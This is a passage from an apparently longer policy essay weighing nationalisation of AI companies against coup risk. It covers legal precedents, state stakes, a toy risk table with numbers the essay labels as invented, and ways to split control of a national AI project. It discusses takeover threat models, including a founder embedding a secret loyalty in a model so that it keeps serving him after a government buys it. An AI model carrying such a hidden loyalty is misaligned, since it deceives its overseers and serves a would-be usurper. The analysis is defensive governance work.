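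In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, a coalition including ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, asked senators to let states go further than federal law. State laws would matter most if a president were helping the company, because state attorneys general do not answer to him. By the time of the November appeals, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slower pace, Congress had passed nothing. According to the Business Times, the Democrats' midterm victories have made a law more likely.

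The design of a power to block AI models would matter as much as its strength. Common Dreams' opinion piece calls for federal licences but warns that they must not let an administration extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to AI. A president who could block any model on his own authority could also hold back every developer except the one helping him.

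## Whether nationalisation would follow, and whether it would lower the risk

People who think a private robot force would defeat itself often expect the state to nationalise the company once the force became visible. Nationalisation can take several forms. Under full ownership, the state acquires the whole company and keeps it. In a temporary seizure, officials run the company during an emergency, but the shareholders still own it and expect to regain control. A minority share gives the state part of the profits and sometimes a few votes. Soft nationalisation gives the state control over the company's decisions without full ownership, through contracts, orders, licences or shares that carry real influence.

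The size of a state's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. The American government took 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without claiming a board seat, according to Fortune (2025). That year it also acquired a single golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as moving production abroad. The company's charter gives that veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions proposals for golden shares that would let governments overrule AI companies when public safety is at risk, a power that one person would hold if the wording followed U.S. Steel's.

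To prevent a coup, the state would need to control who can instruct the company's AI, change its robots' software and switch the machines off. If it bought every share but left those powers with the founder, the country would be little safer.

### Four precedents

| Case | Trigger | Legal basis | Speed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | Freight jams and coal shortages in the First World War | A 1916 law on taking over transport in wartime | Nearly nine months after the country entered the war, but two days after the president's order | The owners got their lines back in March 1920 |
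| Atomic energy, 1946 | The atomic bomb, which the government had built | The Atomic Energy Act | Just under a year from Hiroshima to the law | Congress allowed private reactors in 1954 and private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964 |
| Steel mills, 1952 | A strike due to begin during the Korean War | Powers the president claimed under the constitution | Hours before the strike was due | The Supreme Court ruled against the president after 55 days |
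| Intel stake, 2025 | Trump's call for the chief executive to resign | An agreement with the company, using existing federal funds | 15 days from that call to the deal | The government still holds the shares |

None of these companies was building a private army, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how a government would treat a company that was. President Wilson could take control of the railways quickly because Congress had passed the necessary law sixteen months earlier. The railway companies had spent most of 1917 trying to coordinate their traffic voluntarily, while loaded wagons piled up near the eastern ports. Railway unions later wanted the government to keep the lines, but Congress returned them to their owners.

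When the US government seized the steel mills in 1952, the commerce secretary asked the companies' own presidents to go on running them. That makes sense when the danger is a strike, but not when the danger comes from the managers. A government that seized a robot company would need the company's engineers to make the machines safe, and some of those engineers might still be taking orders from the old owner.

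Of the four cases, atomic energy is the closest to AI in motive, because Congress wanted to keep a dangerous technology out of private hands. But the government already owned the bomb plants, so it did not have to force out a hostile owner.

The Intel case shows how much a president can obtain from a company without seizing it. Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past ties to China, then met him and asked for a tenth of the company. Trump said Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job", according to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*. The government paid for the stake with $5.7 billion in grants it had already awarded to Intel and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave programme, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Malay Mail (2026) reported that the stake was worth more than $50 billion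 by May 2026.

Britain's East India Company had something closer to a private army. It belonged to private shareholders and had more than 200,000 soldiers in India by 1857. Parliament put a government board over the company's political decisions in 1784, an early form of soft nationalisation, but ended its rule only in 1858, after much of its Bengal army had rebelled. The soldiers were thousands of miles from London and never threatened Parliament, which helps explain the delay. Even so, the company had openly kept an army for about a century before the state took it over.

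### What an American president could seize

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is the main legal limit on a president who wants to take over a company. President Truman argued that his constitutional duties let him seize steel mills to maintain supplies for the troops in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that a president's power must come from the constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither allowed the seizure.

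Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence since. In his view, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle labour disputes and had decided against it.

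A president facing a company with an armed robot force would have a better case than Truman had. The Insurrection Act might let him send soldiers to secure the factories, and police could confiscate illegal weapons, but neither step would make the government the company's owner. The Defense Production Act once let presidents requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. A 1948 law still lets a president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill a priority order for the armed forces, though a plotter could avoid that by filling the orders.

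The constitution also requires fair compensation for property that the government takes for public use. OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was $852 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), so full ownership of a leading AI company could cost the government hundreds of billions of dollars. Officials would probably argue that a company caught preparing a coup was worth much less.

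When a court rules could matter as much as how it rules. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before he lost, well over half of a 90-day breakout. In that time an honest president might disarm a company, but a dishonest one could control an illegally seized robot fleet. Truman obeyed the judgment at once, even though steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days, but a leader who had seized robots to stay in power might ignore the court.

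Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). He told TIME that his "guardrail" against AI companies doing "bad things" in general was the Justice Department and the FBI (Anews, *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks*, 2026). No one had built a private robot force when he said this, and he might change his mind if someone did. But he would need help from Congress to take full ownership, and his party lost both chambers in November (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026).

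The prediction that a visible force would lead to nationalisation is therefore too specific. A government that recognised the threat would probably try to secure the machines and arrest the people in charge, and might decide months later who should own the company. If the president were helping the company, he might do none of this.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has already put severe pressure on an AI company without owning any of it. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, and later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which pressures defence contractors to stop using the company's products.

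The Commerce Department later imposed sweeping export controls on Anthropic, according to Axios (2026). Trump told Axios that in June he had come to see the company as a national security threat, though he signalled that relations had since improved. By late September he was having dinner with Amodei.

The dispute was about who sets the limits on military AI, and there is no evidence that officials wanted the models for a coup. But the two uses that Anthropic refused are among those that a leader planning a coup would most want. A supplier's refusal is one of the few checks on such a leader from outside the government. The dispute showed that a president can heavily penalise a company for refusing, without buying a share in it or asking Congress for a new law.

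Lost sales would matter much less to an owner who expected to be running the country in three months.

Futurism quotes Kevin Roose, co-host of the podcast Hard Fork, as worrying that Americans were living through "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalising AI companies. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

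### Who wants public ownership, and why

The American debate in 2026 about public ownership of AI companies was mostly about money. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the top AI companies give half their stock to a public fund that would share the gains from a technology many people fear will take their jobs. A few days later Trump said the public might become "a partner with the companies", according to Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*.

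OpenAI favoured a much smaller share. Altman wanted every leading AI company to give the government 5 per cent, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's own 5 per cent would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, and CNBC described the offer as an attempt to defuse political pressure. When TIME asked Trump in September about taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," and pointed to the profit on Intel. Stan reports that Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in the company.

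Other supporters of public ownership worry more about who controls AI. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose aligning the companies' models with democratic values instead of profit. The journalist Spencer Ackerman has also called for public ownership. An older essay, reposted by Portside, proposes nationalising key parts of AI on safety grounds, because runaway systems could disrupt electricity, food supplies and finance.

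*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* comes closest to addressing coup risk, because it names concentrated power among technology owners as the most urgent danger from AI. But it rejects the senator's plan to take half of AI companies' stock. A public fund could own half of a company without knowing whose instructions its models followed.

Opponents of nationalisation mostly defend markets. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called Senator Sanders' plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats minority stakes as "soft" nationalisation and opposes them along with full ownership. He argues that officials would start choosing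 which companies and technical approaches to support, making it harder for new rivals to emerge. He also expects companies to seek political favours, which matters for coup risk because a company that depends on a president's favour is less likely to refuse him.

The government has already taken or announced stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Cato analyst says Congress did not approve the strategy. Cato's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* adds that 22 of the 41 stakes had only been announced. It also quotes a coalition of advocacy groups who fear that a future government could use its ownership to pursue partisan aims. Their letter is about business policy, but the danger they describe is closer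 to executive overreach than anything Sacks or Thierer emphasises.

A minority share might make a coup slightly easier. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. A company on Forethought's slow route to power needs a government that tolerates its growth. The share could also influence the company's decisions. Scott Lincicome of Cato told Fortune (2025) that Intel might start making impractical decisions to please Trump. If a president and a robot maker each had reasons to do the other favours, they would be closer to the alliance between political power and AI that Davidson fears, and the government would still have no say over the robots' software.

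### Replacing one possible plotter with another

If the state took full control of a company, the owner could no longer use its machines against the state, but a president could gain an AI system and a robot force he had lacked. Whether this made the country safer would depend on how likely the owner and the president each were to attempt a coup, and how likely each was to succeed.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company's owner has a 10 per cent chance of attempting a coup and an attempt would succeed 30 per cent of the time, which makes the risk of a successful coup by the owner 3 per cent. An attempt by the president would succeed 10 per cent of the time without the company's AI, 30 per cent if he had to share control of it with people outside the executive, and 80 per cent if he had sole control. The table adds the owner's and the president's risks together and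 assumes that nationalisation removes the owner's risk completely.

| Chance that the president tries | Company stays private | President controls it alone | Control is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

If the president alone controls the company, nationalisation lowers the risk of a coup only when the chance that he will attempt one is below about 4.3 per cent. That threshold rises to 15 per cent if he has to share control. In this example, how the state divides control matters more than whether it nationalises the company.

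A permanent takeover also has to be safe under future presidents. If each of five successive presidents had a 2 per cent chance of attempting a coup, the chance that at least one would try would be nearly 10 per cent. This is an argument for a temporary seizure with a fixed end date. The government returned the railways to their owners after 26 months, and it could return a robot maker to its shareholders once inspectors had dismantled the weapons and new managers had taken over.

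Nationalising an AI company might not remove its founder's chance to seize power. If he had built a secret loyalty into the company's AI, the system would still serve him after the government had bought it. Officials might then install it in ministries and army bases, unknowingly helping him prepare a coup. A government would have to audit the AI before using it, preferably with systems and engineers from a different developer.

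### One project or several

Nationalising a robot company that was plotting a coup would not necessarily put all advanced AI under state control. If the government took over one company and left its rivals independent, those rivals could still check the government's systems and sell to its opponents. Merging every leading developer into a single national project would be a much bigger step, because it would remove those rivals.

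Supporters of a single project mainly want better security and a slower race. Forethought, which leans against a single project, accepts that centralising development could reduce the pressure to cut corners, allow more spending on safety and make it harder for foreign governments to steal the most capable models. Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

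The best-known version of the argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the government to become deeply involved once officials understood what AI could do, because no start-up could protect the technology from Chinese spies. He also thought it safer to put superintelligence under an elected government with courts and a constitution than under an unelected chief executive.

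That last point is a serious reply to anyone who worries only about presidents, because the law limits a president's term, while a founder with enough voting shares can run a company for decades. But Aschenbrenner's argument relies on courts and legislatures, and a national AI project could replace the soldiers and officials who enforce those institutions' decisions.

Forethought thinks a single project would make a coup more likely, because the whole government would then have the same problems as an army with only one AI supplier. These include secret loyalties that no outsider could check for and flaws shared by every system.

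Exclusive access would also become more likely. Companies now sell their best models partly because they compete for customers. A project without competitors would lack that incentive, and the officials in charge could keep its strongest capabilities for themselves.

How much a merger would add to these dangers depends on how concentrated AI already is. The leading companies are still close rivals, so merging them would remove a check on their power. If one company had already moved far ahead of the others, a government takeover would do less harm, because the monopoly would already exist.

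Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. It does not say how large those risks would have to be, so reasonable people could apply the advice in opposite ways. Someone who expects foreign spies to steal the best models next year may think centralisation is already needed, while someone who thinks a coup is more likely than a catastrophic theft would keep the companies apart. The government could get some of the benefits without merging the companies, for example by requiring several developers to meet the same security standards.

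### Dividing control of a state project

If a government created a single project, Forethought would prefer a public-private partnership to outright nationalisation. It would also want several organisations to sell access to the project's models. A critic or political opponent whom officials cut off from one seller could then go to another, though every seller's models would have the same flaws. Under its proposal, legislators, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project, and no senior official could make major decisions alone.

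The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a useful model for nationalising AI. It gave the nuclear programme to five civilian commissioners, whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. A joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives oversaw the commission, which had to keep it fully informed. No more than five of the nine members from each chamber could belong to the same party. Private companies and a university ran many of the plants and laboratories under contract, so the government owned the technology but did not directly employ everyone who understood it.

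The Act divided control over making bombs much better than control over using them. The president could order the commission to deliver weapons to the military, and the decision to use them came to be his alone. A state AI project set up the same way might stop a disloyal commissioner or general, but it would leave the president in control of the finished machines.

Forethought mentions another wartime arrangement, the Quebec Agreement of 1943, as a model for sharing decisions between countries. The United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. An ally could hold a similar veto over changes to the most powerful AI systems. But the agreement was secret, even from most of Congress, and it lapsed within a few years. An ally's veto would also be hard to defend at home, since a president could say foreigners were disarming the country.

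American constitutional law rules out some obvious designs. Congress could not give one of its committees a veto over how the president used the project's AI, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president may veto. In 1986 the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove, such as the head of the Government Accountability Office, cannot exercise executive power. The Office could inspect the AI's logs and report what it found, but its head could not hold one of the keys needed to operate the system.

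Independent commissioners are also a weaker safeguard than they were in 1946. The original Act let the president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to remove the heads of some independent agencies. A president who could replace all five commissioners would effectively control every vote on the commission.

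Judges already decide whether police may search a house or tap a phone, and a law could also require a court order before officials use the project's AI for surveillance or force inside the country. The law could require a private contractor to hold one of the keys for changing the models' instructions, so that neither the government nor the contractor could change them alone. This check would work only if each had a reason to refuse the other. A contractor that depended on the government for nearly all its income, or that officials could label a supply-chain risk, would find it hard to refuse.

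In parliamentary systems, legislators can have a more direct role. German law requires parliament to approve most armed missions abroad, and a similar rule could cover a state AI system able to direct weapons. But parliamentary governments usually have a majority, so the threshold for approval would need to be high enough to require some opposition votes.

Control over money is one strong power that Congress does not have to share. It could fund a national AI project for only a year at a time and require the machines to shut down if the funding lapsed. Legislators could then end the project by not renewing the funding, whereas a law to abolish it would need the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. A president who already had a working robot force might keep using it after the money ran out, so the shutdown would have to be technical as well as legal, with the contractor's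 key expiring on the day the funding lapsed.
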